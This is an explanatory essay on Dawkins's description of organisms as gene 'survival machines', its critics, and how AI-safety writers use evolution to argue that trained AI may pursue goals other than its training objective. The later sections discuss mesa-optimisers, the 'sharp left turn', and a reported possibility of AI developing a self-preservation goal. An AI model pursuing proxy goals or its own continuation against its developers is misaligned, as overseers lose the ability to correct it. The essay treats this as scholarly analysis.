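# Dawkins's "survival machines" sentence and the argument from evolution to misaligned AI

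## What Dawkins wrote and what his words meant

*The Selfish Gene* (1976) is a book about evolution and animal behaviour by the British zoologist Richard Dawkins. By 2016 it had sold over a million copies and appeared in more than 25 translations, according to *Forty years of The Selfish Gene are not enough* (Yanai and Lercher, 2016). Dawkins argued that natural selection is best understood from the gene's standpoint. Genes outlast the bodies that carry them by many generations, and bodies have the features they have because those features helped their genes survive. One sentence in the preface expresses this view by describing living things as robots. Critics have read the sentence as a claim that genes dictate what people do. Other writers have since used the same picture to argue that an artificial intelligence may come to want something other than what its makers trained it for, much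 as humans, whom selection shaped to spread genes, want many other things.

### The sentence in the preface

Dawkins begins the preface by saying that the book should be read "almost as though it were science fiction", because he designed it to appeal to the imagination, but he insists that it is science. He then writes, "We are survival machines—robot vehicles blindly programmed to preserve the selfish molecules known ..." He adds that this truth still astonishes him, that he has known it for years without getting fully used to it, and that he hopes to astonish others.

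Many people now meet the sentence in a list of quotations. Goodreads' *The Selfish Gene Quotes* quotes it accurately. LitCharts' study guide *The Selfish Gene* drops "the" before "selfish molecules", which does little harm, although the word helps show that Dawkins meant all genes, not a special selfish class of them. The order of the Goodreads list is more misleading, because the list begins with another line from the book, about humans being "born selfish", that Dawkins has disowned.

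Dawkins began teaching the idea in 1966, when the ethologist Niko Tinbergen asked him to lecture at Oxford. As Dawkins (1996) recalled in *A Survival Machine*, he taught students to think of animals as machines carrying their own instructions. He credits the substance of the idea to earlier biologists, above all W. D. Hamilton and George C. Williams, and says his own contribution was the rhetoric and spelling out the implications. The sentence is a vivid statement of what he calls "standard Darwinism", and readers need some of that Darwinism to understand it.

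### Genes, selection and Hamilton's rule

A gene is a stretch of hereditary material that passes, in copies, from parent to offspring. Alternative versions of a gene are called alleles. In natural selection, some inherited variants become more common because their bearers leave more descendants. In one of Dawkins's examples, a new allele causes a series of changes in the growing embryo that give the adult slightly sharper claws. The animal catches more prey and leaves more young, so the new allele ends up in more bodies than the old one.

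Dawkins used "gene" to mean any stretch of chromosome that holds together long enough for selection to act on it. This is a looser unit than the molecular biologist's cistron, which is roughly the length that codes for one protein chain. Sexual reproduction cuts and splices the chromosomes in every generation, so a short stretch may come through intact for thousands of generations, while the full set of genes in one person breaks up as soon as that person has children.

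Selection of this kind explains claws easily. It has more trouble with an animal that helps another at its own expense, since the helper would seem to leave fewer descendants than a neighbour who helps nobody. Hamilton solved the problem in 1964. An allele that makes its bearer help a relative can spread through the relative, who may carry a copy of the same allele. The condition, now known as Hamilton's rule, is

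*r* × *B* > *C*

where *C* is the cost to the helper and *B* the benefit to the relative, both counted in expected offspring. The relatedness, *r*, is the chance that the relative has inherited a copy of a given gene from the same recent ancestor. It is one half for full brothers and sisters, a quarter for half-siblings and an eighth for first cousins. Helping a sister therefore pays, in this currency, only if she gains more than twice what the helper loses.

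Selection acts on differences, so *r* depends on how much more likely a relative is to carry an allele that has rivals than a random member of the population is. People often object that *r* should be close to one for everybody because any two people share nearly all their DNA, but DNA that everyone carries has no rival to displace and so does not count toward *r*.

Selection tends to increase what Hamilton called inclusive fitness. This counts an organism's own offspring, except those it owes to the help of others, and adds the organism's effect on each relative's number of offspring, weighted by relatedness.

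Dawkins applied the rule to the runt of a litter. Suppose a ration of milk would add 1 to the expected offspring of a healthy piglet, but only 0.3 to those of the runt, who will probably die young anyway. If the runt gives up his ration, he loses 0.3, while his litter-mate's gain counts as 0.5 after halving. An allele that makes a badly undersized piglet stop struggling will then do better than one that makes him fight on. If the milk were worth 0.6 to him, the allele for fighting on would do better. Dawkins wrote that the runt should die "gracefully and willingly", and preferably let his family eat him, once the care he takes would do him less than half the good it would do his litter-mates.

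"Should" here describes which allele would spread, not what is morally right. The runt needs only a body that stops competing when he is far smaller than the rest, and does not have to calculate a fraction. A mother is equally related to all her young, so selection on her favours cutting the runt off as soon as the milk would do even slightly more good elsewhere. Selection on the runt favours giving up only later, so there is a range in which selection favours a mother who refuses and a runt who goes on begging.

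### Word by word

Dawkins makes clear at the start of the book's third chapter that "we" means every living thing, including animals, plants, bacteria and viruses. "Survival" refers to the survival of genes, so a Pacific salmon that spawns once and dies has still worked well as a survival machine. The word "molecules" also needs care, because a particular DNA molecule may last only months, while its sequence persists through repeated copying.

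Dawkins defines "selfish" in his first chapter by effects. An entity behaves selfishly if it raises its own chances of survival at the expense of another's, whatever it feels or intends. A selfish gene is one whose effects have tended to make it more numerous than its alleles. *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing* explains that genes are treated as if they had interests because only genes pass from parent to offspring, while organisms and their traits perish in every generation. The same article cites Dawkins's warning that "we must not think of genes as conscious, purposeful agents". *The two languages of science* uses the preface sentence as its example of a metaphor that nobody should read literally but that is useful for the picture it creates.

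Selfishness in this sense is compatible with a great deal of cooperation. The runt's allele is selfish even though it leads the runt to sacrifice itself. Genes within one body also mostly work together. According to Dawkins, this is because they all leave the body by the same route, in sperm or eggs, so whatever helps the body reproduce helps all of them. Transposable elements are an exception. These stretches of DNA copy themselves into other parts of the genome and can spread without benefiting the organism.

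**"Blindly"** means that nobody wrote the program with a goal in mind. A dog breeder knows what sort of dog they want, whereas nature, as Jamie Weir put it in The Freethinker in June 2026, "selects blindly". An allele becomes common because of what it did in past bodies under past conditions, so selection cannot prepare an animal for circumstances its ancestors never met, except by luck.

The word "**programmed**" emphasizes that genes act in advance. Dawkins says genes "can't pick things up, catch things, eat things, or run around", so they act through a body whose construction they influence beforehand. He liked to explain this with computers. Programming a machine in advance doesn't settle how much it will learn or decide once it is running.

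The word **robot** has caused most of the trouble, because in ordinary speech a robot is stiff and stupid. In an endnote to the 1989 second edition, Dawkins replied that robots can learn and be creative, and that even the robots in Karel Čapek's 1920 play, which introduced the word, end up falling in love. He asked his non-religious critics what they thought they were, if not very complicated robots. He used the word to mean a physical mechanism without a supernatural driver, and being a robot in that sense would not make humans any less flexible.

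### Replicators, vehicles and "born selfish"

The 1976 book switches rather freely between calling genes selfish and calling animals selfish. Dawkins says his thinking became clearer in 1978, and he set out the distinction between replicators and vehicles in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982) and in a chapter he added to *The Selfish Gene* in 1989. A replicator is anything that gets copied. The replicators that matter for evolution influence their own chances of being copied, and in practice these are genes. A vehicle is the unit that houses replicators and works to pass them on, usually an individual organism.

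Something is copied, in this sense, if changes to it are passed on. Some stick insects reproduce without mating, so a mother's daughters look like copies of her. If she loses a leg, they still hatch with six, but if one of her genes mutates, they inherit the mutation. The genes are therefore copied, while the insect only appears to be. Biologists had long argued over whether selection acts on genes or on individuals. The distinction removes much of that disagreement, since individuals live or die, and genes become more or less common as a result. Dawkins repeated the point in *This Is My Vision Of "Life"*, where he calls both of them units of selection, "but in different senses".

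In the first chapter of *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins urged readers to teach generosity and altruism "because we are born selfish". That line looks plainly wrong once replicators are distinguished from vehicles. Selfish replicators can build generous vehicles, so the selfishness of a newborn's genes implies nothing about its character. In his introduction to the thirtieth-anniversary edition of 2006, Dawkins called "born selfish" misleading and asked readers to mentally delete the sentence and others like it.

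### The quarrel over determinism

Mary Midgley, an English moral philosopher, attacked the book in a 1979 article called "Gene-juggling". Rodríguez Palenzuela (2026) remarks in *Mary Midgley contra el gen egoísta* that the article is less well remembered than the book. Midgley wrote that genes can no more be selfish or unselfish than atoms can be jealous. Her more serious complaint was that Dawkins had used a word for human motives to smuggle in a bleak theory of them. Dawkins replied in the same journal in 1981. He protested at her hostility and pointed out that biologists define selfishness and altruism purely by behaviour and its effects, and that he had said so in the book.

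Dawkins was right about the definition, and Midgley had given it too little attention. The text better supports her complaint that his meaning drifts. He writes in the first chapter that gene selfishness "will usually give rise to selfishness in individual behaviour", which is a claim about animals and people and does not follow from the definition. When he withdrew "born selfish" twenty-seven years after her critique, he conceded part of her objection.

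Critics also accused Dawkins of genetic determinism, the view that genes fix what a person will do regardless of upbringing or circumstances. The Scientist's *Life With Selfish Genes* names the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the neurobiologist Steven Rose among these critics. They charged that the ideas of Dawkins and of the entomologist E. O. Wilson made aggression and war the inevitable product of our genes. The passage they cited most was at the end of the second chapter, on what became of the ancient replicators. Dawkins wrote that they now swarm "in huge colonies, safe inside gigantic lumbering robots", that they are in you and in me, and that "they created us, body and mind".

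Rose, the psychologist Leon Kamin and the geneticist Richard Lewontin quoted this in *Not in Our Genes* (1984) but changed "created" to "control", so that the genes "control us, body and mind". Dawkins protested in the 1989 endnotes that the two verbs mean very different things. Genes create a body by influencing how it develops. To control it, they would have to determine what it does from then on, and Dawkins observed that people defy their genes whenever they use contraception. Elsewhere in the notes he writes that genes influence behaviour statistically, and that other influences can modify or reverse their effect.

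The misquotation is real and changes the meaning, but Dawkins's own prose often suggests his critics' reading. In *A Survival Machine*, years after the endnote, he describes genes as "manipulating the bodies they ride about in", which a reader could reasonably take to mean control.

In *The Music of Life* (2006), the physiologist Denis Noble rewrote Dawkins's "lumbering robots" passage with the roles reversed. In his version, genes are trapped in huge colonies inside highly intelligent beings. The organism is the system that allows their code to be read, and we are the ultimate rationale for their existence. Noble argued that both versions fit every known fact and that no experiment could decide between them.

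This is persuasive as a point about rhetoric, since "safe inside" and "trapped" describe the same molecules in the same cells. But genes and bodies differ in how they are inherited, as the stick insect illustrates. Changes in genes pass down the generations and accumulate, while changes to bodies, with few exceptions, do not. Dawkins relied on something similar in a video discussion with Noble. He said that one could carve the letters of Noble's genome in granite, keep them for ten thousand years, and then use them to recreate an identical twin of Noble. That claim is stronger than the argument needs. The letters would do nothing without a living egg cell to read them, which is the sort of dependence Noble has in mind.

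Noble has also argued, in *Modern physiology vindicates Darwin's dream*, that the selfishness of genes is untestable. If a selfish gene is defined as one that increases in number, finding that successful genes have increased tests nothing. And if all genes are selfish, the word doesn't identify any property that a physiologist could look for. Both points are sound objections to "selfish" as a hypothesis about particular genes, but Dawkins offers it as a way of seeing, which is valuable for the explanations it rules out. A trait must have been good for the genes that made it, not just vaguely advantageous. Hamilton's rule also supplies quantities that fieldworkers can try to measure.

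*We've got biology wrong, and that's why the Human Genome Project failed* (Noble, Noble and Bourret) extends Noble's case to molecular biology. The paper takes "created us, body and mind" as the moment when biology became a determinate, one-way process from DNA to organism. It cites a 2012 experiment in which DNA copied itself in purely chemical conditions with about one error per 4,000 base pairs, the letters of the genetic code. At that rate, a human genome of three billion base pairs would pick up about 750,000 errors each time it was copied. Living cells make no more than one error per ten billion base pairs, or less than one per genome, because they have enzymes that find and repair mistakes. So DNA does not replicate itself unaided. This is compatible with Dawkins's argument, which requires accurate copying but no particular mechanism for it. The repair enzymes are also products of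 genes, and alleles that improve repair can spread like any others.

The quarrel resumed in 2026, the book's fiftieth year. In June, Andrew Brown complained in the Church Times that Dawkins had denied all agency to the agents that do the selecting. In October, the historian of biology Nathaniel Comfort wrote in *Nature* that readers would now do better with other books. The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne replied within the month in *Nathaniel Comfort’s misguided take on The Selish Gene at 50* (Coyne 2026), which reproduces Comfort's central paragraph. Comfort is troubled by the determinism "baked into" the gene's-eye view, by an implication that traits such as aggression are hard-wired, and by the passivity of the organism, "a 'vehicle', a mere 'replicator'". That last phrase conflates two things Dawkins had carefully separated, because an organism is a vehicle and not a replicator.

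Coyne replies that selfish genes need not produce selfish or aggressive individuals, and calls the belief that they must one of the most common misunderstandings of the book. But he insists that organisms *are* passive, because the behaviour by which they affect the spread of genes is itself a product of genes, and the whole process is deterministic, with no room for will or purpose. Comfort attacks a different thesis. Determinism in Coyne's sense is a view about physical causes in general, and would apply equally to a person whose character came entirely from schooling, so it does not imply that aggression is hard-wired. "Passive" is also an odd word for an animal that learns, chooses a mate and builds a dam, even if selection shaped its capacity to do all three.

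Comfort prefers the Extended Evolutionary Synthesis, which gives more weight to how organisms alter their surroundings, adjust their own development and pass on chemical marks attached to their DNA. Coyne, following the biologist Doug Futuyma, thinks existing theory can accommodate these additions. A beaver's dam, for example, changes the conditions under which beavers evolve, but Dawkins had already treated the dam as an effect of beaver genes. Chemical marks would matter for long-term evolution if they persisted and spread independently of the DNA sequence, but Coyne knows of almost no cases where they have.

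## How genes build a brain that acts on its own

In the fourth chapter of *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins explains how genes can build an animal that then makes its own decisions. He starts from a difference in speed. Genes affect a body by controlling which proteins its cells make, and growing an embryo this way can take months, while behaviour happens in seconds or less. A mouse that sees an owl's shadow has to run before any newly made protein could help it. Some genes do switch on in nerve cells within minutes of an experience, which matters for memory, but this is too slow to help the mouse escape. So genes have to build a nervous system that can react without them.

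Dawkins compares this to writing a chess program. The programmer cannot help once a game has begun. He can't store the right reply to every position, and the computer can't search every possible game, because there are far too many. So he supplies the rules of movement and some general advice, such as not leaving the king unguarded. The program then works out each move for itself, and it can beat a programmer who is a mediocre player.

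His other comparison comes from *A for Andromeda*, a science-fiction novel by Fred Hoyle and John Elliot. A civilisation 200 light-years away wants to influence other worlds. A radio message would take 200 years to arrive and a reply another 200, so conversation is impractical. The Andromedans instead broadcast one long message of instructions for building and programming a computer. People on Earth decode it and build the machine, which is well on its way to ruling the world when the hero takes an axe to it. The Andromedans cannot know that the computer exists, and it makes every decision itself. It still serves their interests because they wrote a program that could cope with planets they knew nothing about.

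Influence at this distance can still be quite specific. Dawkins's example is Walter Rothenbuhler's work on honeybees. Workers of some strains uncap the wax cells of diseased grubs and throw the grubs out, while workers of other strains do neither. Rothenbuhler crossed the two kinds, and the hybrids did neither. When he crossed the hybrids back to the hygienic strain, some of the new colonies did both, some did neither, and some opened the cells but left the grubs inside. He suspected that some of the colonies that did neither had inherited the tendency to throw grubs out but never had the chance to show it. He took the caps off himself, and half of the colonies that had done neither removed the grubs. Later mapping pointed to more than the two genes he had inferred, but his result shows that a gene "for" a behaviour makes a difference to how the nervous system develops, and the nervous system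 then produces the behaviour when the bee meets an open cell.

### Rewards and failed predictions

Genes cannot think about what a distant planet might be like, as the Andromedans could. Dawkins uses the word "prediction" for something much simpler. Polar bear genes "predict" cold and snow by building a thick white coat, because bodies with such coats survived in the past. If the Arctic changed so fast that a cub was born in a tropical desert, the cub would have developed normally, but its coat would be fatal there, and its genes would die with it.

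Animals that learn can cope with more variety. Dawkins imagines genes equipping a brain with a list of rewards (a sweet taste, orgasm, mild temperature, a smiling child) and a list of punishments (pain, nausea, an empty stomach, a screaming child). The brain repeats whatever leads to a reward and avoids whatever leads to a punishment. The genes can therefore specify much less. The same liking for sweetness can lead children in a forest and children on a coast to learn to find quite different foods, although no particular food is on the list.

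The list still depends on predictions, and Dawkins names three cases where they fail. Saccharin tastes sweet but provides no energy. Masturbation brings orgasm with no chance of conception. Sugar does nourish, but people with unlimited access to it eat enough to harm themselves. Sweetness is a proxy for nourishment, meaning that it is easier to detect than nourishment and usually accompanied it in the past. Saccharin provides the proxy without the target, while sugar provides both, but beyond some amount, more sweetness no longer means better nourishment.

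Learning does not fix these failures. It changes how an animal gets sweet tastes but mostly not how much it likes them, so an animal that learns quickly finds sweet food sooner. Nausea can put a person off a particular food, but only because nausea is also on the list of built-in rewards and punishments.

Brains can also try out actions in imagination, where a mistake does little harm. Dawkins calls this simulation, and speculates that consciousness is its most developed form. He describes a long trend in which genes set the general policy while brains took over more and more of the decisions. The logical end of that trend, he says, would be for the genes to give the brain a single instruction, "do whatever you think best to keep us alive". He says no species has reached that point.

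One reason is the amount of calculation it would take. Page (2026), in *What AI progress teaches us about human psychology*, describes evolution as a designer and the animal as its agent, but warns that this is only a metaphor because evolution has no goals. Ready-made responses fail in a rich environment because situations differ in countless details, so the agent needs to make decisions. But an animal that had to work out how every possible action would affect its reproduction would need far more computing power than any nervous system has. Page thinks AI engineers now face a closely related problem. The argument is convincing for an animal that calculates everything from scratch, but weaker for people, who could in principle aim at leaving many descendants and rely on rules of thumb along the way, as they do when they aim at getting rich.

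### Adaptation-executers

In 1992 John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, called organisms "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is a feature that selection built because it helped ancestors reproduce, and an adaptation-executer acts on such features without aiming at reproduction. In their example, Susan salts her eggs. The useful questions are what mechanism gives her a taste for salt, and how that mechanism suited the needs and supplies of people in the Pleistocene, the long age of hunting and gathering before farming. It is a mistake to ask how salting her eggs increases her fitness. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same point about chocolate in Read the Sequences, a collection of his essays. Human taste buds suit a world of apples, roast rabbit and near-starvation, but people now use them among cheap sweets and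 constant advertising.

A chess program only executes instructions, but it also makes sense to say that it is trying to win, so both descriptions can apply to the same program. The distinction still matters because programs differ in what they do when their usual habits stop working. A program that searches for checkmate may usually play like one that only tries to keep its most valuable pieces, but the first will sacrifice its queen to get checkmate, while the second will keep the queen and may lose the game. Similarly, somebody who cared only about fitness would lose interest in saccharine on learning that it has no calories.

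Contraception is a harder test, because people use it for different reasons. A woman who wanted only to have as many surviving descendants as possible might still take the pill to space her births, if that helped more of her children survive. She would stop as soon as it lowered the total she could expect. A woman who wants what used to lead to descendants, such as sex, affection and comfort, and perhaps a child or two to love, would use contraception whenever another pregnancy got in the way of those things, even if she had fewer descendants as a result. A duchess who needs an heir to keep an estate in the family pursues reproduction as a means. She may try as hard for a child as someone who cares only about fitness, but once the estate is safe, she has no further reason to have children.

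All three might take the same pill in the same month, so contraceptive use alone doesn't show what a person wants. It is stronger evidence when someone knows that a choice will leave them fewer descendants, makes it anyway, and doesn't regret it. The psychologist Steven Pinker, for example, who had chosen not to have children, wrote in *How the Mind Works* (1997) that if his genes didn't like it, they could go jump in the lake. Low birth rates have since become standard evidence for the claim that most people are like Pinker in this respect.

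### Rebelling against the genes

Dawkins had made such defiance a general principle in the last sentence of chapter 11, which ended the 1976 edition: "We, alone on earth, can rebel against the tyranny of the selfish replicators." The chapter proposes that culture has its own replicators, which he named memes, such as tunes, ideas and fashions that spread from brain to brain by imitation. He thought people could use their foresight, which genes and memes lack, to cultivate a disinterested altruism that has no place in nature.

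Rose, Kamin and Lewontin, who had accused Dawkins of determinism, thought he was now contradicting himself. They argued in *Not in Our Genes* that he and Wilson first made behaviour a product of the genes and then, to escape the unpleasant consequences, brought in a free will that could overrule the genes. They called this a return to Descartes, who held that the mind is separate from the body. Dawkins answered in a 1989 endnote with the example of sexual desire. It evolved by natural selection, so genes must influence it, yet his critics presumably restrain theirs when social life requires it. This restraint doesn't require an immaterial soul. He wrote that brains are separate and independent enough from genes to rebel against them.

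This is a good answer, and much of it was already in the first edition. In chapter 4 Dawkins wrote that brains can rebel against the genes, for instance by refusing to have as many children as they could. The closing line would contradict the rest of the book only if he had claimed that genes have control from moment to moment, and chapter 4 largely explains why they cannot. "Tyranny" was a poor word, though, because a tyrant gives orders and can punish people who ignore them.

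His two examples of rebellion are also less alike than he suggests. People who use contraception are often satisfying an evolved desire while avoiding the pregnancy it used to lead to. People who restrain themselves are resisting an evolved desire, which is not the same as acting against their genes. Restraint may well leave them with more descendants if it keeps them out of fights or preserves a marriage.

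The Canadian psychologist Keith Stanovich built a programme on Dawkins's last line. In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), he accepts Dawkins's picture of humans as vehicles and looks for what he calls an "escape hatch". He admits that "interactor", the philosopher David Hull's preferred term, describes an active organism better than "vehicle", but he keeps "vehicle" because it is insulting and he hopes the insult will move people to reform how they think.

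Stanovich argues that people can escape their genes' control because a slower, analytic system in the brain can override its many automatic processes, which he calls the "autonomous set of systems". Genes control the automatic processes closely and the analytic system more loosely. Prospect's *What drives the human* explains that he separates evolutionary rationality, which serves the genes, from instrumental rationality, which serves the person's goals. The two often coincide, because a gene usually does better in a body that stays alive, at least until the children are grown. They diverge partly because people no longer live in the environment they evolved in.

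Serving one's own goals is not always an improvement. Metapsychology's review of *The Robot's Rebellion* gives the example of a drug addict who wants to keep taking drugs. It also discusses Stanovich's worry about memes, which can spread by getting people to act in ways that do them no good. Someone who escapes the influence of their genes may only have come under the influence of an advertiser or a cult. Stanovich therefore needs people to examine their goals as well as their impulses, but the standards they use will also come from upbringing, culture and evolved feelings. A dieter who refuses cake to be healthy or look good makes a real choice, but "escape" is a strong word for it, because that desire and the desire for sugar both have an evolutionary history.

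### Dennett's robot

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1995) imagines a survival machine whose passenger is a person. In his thought experiment, you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way to get there is to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. Something has to protect the capsule and supply it with energy. A fixed installation, like a plant, could not move out of the way if somebody decided to build a freeway through it. So you put the capsule inside a giant robot that can find energy and avoid danger.

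You will be unconscious, so the robot has to make its own plans. It will also meet other robots with their own sleepers. Some may be worth cooperating with and others may be parasites, and since your robot has no foolproof way to tell them apart, it has to make quick and risky judgements. It will set itself secondary goals in circumstances you could not foresee, and some of those goals may lead it into century-long projects that do you no good. Another robot might even persuade it to put some other mission ahead of yours. All its preferences will derive from the ones you gave it, but they may no longer serve you.

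Dennett was arguing against some philosophers' view that a machine's states have only borrowed meaning, given to them by the machine's makers. He replies that humans are survival machines too. If being made for another's ends makes the robot's meanings borrowed, then human meanings are borrowed from genes, which have no meanings at all. He thinks it makes more sense to accept that both the robot and the human have meanings of their own. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalls being surprised that philosophers dismissed the survival-machine premise as too radical, even though biologists did not dispute it.

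The argument works against anyone who denies that the robot can have real meaning simply because somebody built it for a purpose. It is weaker against John Searle, one of the philosophers Dennett had in mind, who traced meaning to the biology of the brain. On Searle's view, a brain could have real thoughts whatever process produced it, and a robot made of other materials might have none.

The robot behaves the same way however that dispute is settled. Dennett's engineers give it an ultimate goal, to preserve the sleeper until 2401, and it works out the rest. This goal is close to the single instruction that Dawkins said no species had reached, but the sleeper is still not safe, because the robot can misjudge how to protect the sleeper and other robots can persuade it to abandon the goal. Human brains began with no instruction about genes, only a liking for sweetness, a fear of pain and other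 such stand-ins.

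## The evolution argument, and whether humans miss evolution's target

Several writers on AI safety see a warning in this gap between what selection favoured and what people want. Engineers don't write most of a modern AI's behaviour by hand. They choose a training objective, which is a score, and an automatic process adjusts the system's internal numbers until it scores well. The finished system may pursue something that merely went along with a good score during training, as sweetness went along with nourishment. In steps, the argument runs:

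1. Natural selection optimised humans for inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Humans pursue other things, even when they understand what selection favoured.
3. Training an AI resembles natural selection in the respects that matter.
4. So a trained AI may well pursue something other than its training objective.

"May well" can be read weakly or strongly. The weak conclusion is that misalignment can happen, and one genuine case is enough to support it. The strong conclusion is that it will happen by default and be bad enough to cause a disaster. We can't tell from one species how often this kind of process goes wrong, so the strong conclusion needs other evidence. Much of the disagreement comes from people attacking one conclusion while their opponents defend the other.

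### From human motives to trained machines

Yudkowsky wrote a series of posts on evolution in late 2007, mostly about human motives, that took up Tooby and Cosmides's idea of adaptation-executers. He pointed out that nobody before the twentieth century had the concept of inclusive genetic fitness, so nobody could have been aiming at it.

The vocabulary that AI researchers now use came twelve years later. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did all the searching. In machine learning, the **base optimiser** is the training process, which searches through possible settings of a neural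 network for those that do well on the training objective. If the resulting network also searches for ways to reach a goal, it is a **mesa-optimiser**, from a Greek word for "below". Programmers choose the training objective, but they don't write the mesa-optimiser's goal, which is whatever happened to produce good scores.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary maze. An AI earns a point for reaching a door, and every door in training is red, so the goals "go to doors" and "go to red things" lead to the same score. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the AI may navigate expertly to the red objects. They call the task of making the network's own goal match the training objective *inner* alignment. *Outer* alignment is the task of choosing a training objective that matches what the programmers want.

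Hubinger and colleagues use evolution to explain these terms. Selection is the base optimiser, and inclusive fitness is its objective. Plants only carry out rules of thumb that selection has favoured, but human brains also search for ways to reach goals, so people can do things that are new to evolution, such as building computers or deciding not to have children. In a footnote, they say they do not expect the analogy "to live up to intense scrutiny". They offer it as an evocative comparison and, to some extent, an existence proof, which would support only the weak conclusion. They use separate arguments about how training works to make the case that the problem is likely.

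Yudkowsky relied more on evolution in June 2022. He wrote that training a system hard on an exact objective doesn't create a copy of that objective inside it, and gave humans as the example. He also noted that humans diverged from genetic fitness long after they took up farming, when modern contraception arrived in a burst of technology too quick for selection to respond to. An AI might likewise seem well behaved for a long time as its abilities grow, and then stop behaving well.

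Later that month Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), named this possibility the "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour does not. Soares wrote that apes ate because they were hungry and could not have reasoned about fitness. Humans can, but they still don't eat for the sake of their genes, and they invented condoms. MIRI's essay *The Problem* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, both from 2025, use the comparison to support the strong conclusion.

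By November 2026 the argument had reached university teaching. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026), lecture notes for third- and fourth-year students, calls humans "a famous example" of a system whose goals differ from the objective that produced it, and mentions contraception and the taste for sweet food. Hanada draws the weak conclusion that nothing guarantees a match between a trained system's goal and its training objective.

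None of these writers appears to cite Dawkins's sentence about survival machines. Hubinger and colleagues cite no biologist in their passage on evolution, and Yudkowsky draws on Tooby and Cosmides. A Korean newspaper column, ETNews' *[과학산책]'디지털 종(種)'의 출현과 반역할 힘* (2026), does apply Dawkins's words to AI. It starts from his remark that we have the power to turn against our creators, and puts AI in the place of "we" and humans in the place of the genes. This is a different worry, because a rebel knows what its creator wants and turns against it, whereas the AI in the maze never had the goal of reaching doors.

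### What Dawkins has said about AI

*The Selfish Gene* draws no conclusion of this kind about machines. Dawkins uses computers in the book to explain genes. The Andromeda story even points the other way, since its computer keeps serving the makers who could not supervise it. The book does speculate about machine consciousness. Hoskin recalls in *Dawkins's leap of faith* that the fourth chapter suggested consciousness might arise when a brain's model of the world comes to include a model of itself, and that computers might reach that point too.

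In August 2026 an interviewer asked Dawkins what the idea of survival machines implies for AI. According to BigGo ファイナンス's *ドーキンス氏「AIに自己保存の目標が生まれる可能性も…人間の武器は驚異と懐疑」* (2026), he replied that a goal of self-preservation could emerge in something similar to existing AIs, but thought it unlikely that people would deliberately release artificial survival machines with an engineered equivalent of reproduction. He was also sceptical of attempts to predict how AI will evolve.

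Dawkins did not reason from people's failure to pursue fitness, so his remark about reproduction is not the evolution argument. It follows more directly from his own theory, in which a survival machine works for replicators and natural selection can act only on things that are copied with changes. An AI could still come to protect itself for other reasons, such as being unable to finish a task if somebody switches it off.

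### Is fitness a target or a measurement?

The biologist PZ Myers complained in *Biology don't care* (Pharyngula, 2026) that AI advocates use evolutionary concepts in a "crude, mangled, ignorant way". Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI risk, makes the much more specific complaint that people who say selection optimised humans for fitness mistake a measurement for a target.

Sotala imagines somebody breeding moths for a light colour. A single gene has a light allele and a dark one, and 100 moths start with 60 per cent light alleles:

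| Moth's two alleles | Moths | Moths allowed to breed | Light alleles passed on | Dark alleles passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light, light | 36 | 36 | 3,600 | 0 |
| Light, dark | 48 | 36 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Dark, dark | 16 | 8 | 0 | 800 |

Each breeding moth contributes 100 sperm or eggs. The 120 light alleles in the first generation become 5,400, a fitness of 45, and the 80 dark alleles become 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. The light allele's share rises from 60 to 67.5 per cent. The breeder was selecting for lightness, and the two fitness figures measure how strongly. It would be odd to say the breeder was optimising the moths for fitness, since whatever a breeder selects has the highest fitness by definition.

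In the wild, the trait that selection favours also keeps changing. English peppered moths were mostly light until soot blackened the trees around factories. Dark moths were then harder for birds to see, and they became more common. When the air cleared, light moths took over again. Selection can even lower a population's average fitness. A bush that grows a trunk can shade its neighbours and take their water, so trunks spread. Once every plant has a trunk, they all shade each other and grow wood with resources that the bushes put into fruit, so they leave fewer offspring than the bushes did.

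Sotala's definition has scholarly support. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) examines four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and argues that under each, fitness measures the intensity of selection. This would explain why biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

But the moth breeder likes light moths and would go on liking them whatever happened to their numbers, whereas nothing in a sooty wood prefers dark moths. Selection favoured dark moths only while they left more young than light ones, and it favoured fur, venom and a sweet tooth on the same condition. Leaving more copies than the rival version is the one thing all favoured traits had in common, so it is a natural summary of what selection favours, even though nobody was aiming at it.

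One reply to Sotala is that calling fitness "the objective" is sloppy, but the argument doesn't depend on it. On this view, it is enough that selection favoured certain drives because of what they used to lead to, and that the drives persist when they lead to something else. This matters most for abstract drives, such as curiosity or the fear of death, which leave people to work out what to do. For example, people eradicated smallpox out of very old motives, but through behaviour that selection had never had a chance to favour, because for most of history no one could wipe out a disease.

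Sotala accepts the weak conclusion on these grounds but rejects the strong one, adding that people from any century would have cheered the end of smallpox. If an AI carried its values into new situations as recognisably as that, people might be quite happy with the result. He has a point, but his example has humans judging other humans who share their drives, which leaves open whether the outcome also suited whatever shaped those drives.

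A related objection is that "evolution's objective" is ambiguous. It could mean an allele becoming more common than its rivals, an organism's inclusive fitness, or the size of a species' population. One of these can increase without the others, as when a transposable element spreads through a genome without helping the organism. Genes can also spread without organisms caring about them, so human indifference to genes isn't a malfunction. Soares agrees that evolution can't want anything, but he isn't reassured. An AI might likewise decide that human wishes were too confused to count as clear goals, and it might not care anyway.

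### What people would trade for more copies

Soares uses a series of hypothetical offers to test whether people care only about spreading their genes. In one, you would die now, and something would then use your atoms to spread your genes as widely as possible. Somebody who cared only about inclusive fitness would consider this close to the best offer imaginable, but most people would find it abhorrent. In another, a surgeon would replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a calculating device that was better at finding safe places with plenty of food. The surgeon would also adjust your attractiveness to make up for any mates you lost by becoming duller company. Soares would refuse, and he expects that others would too.

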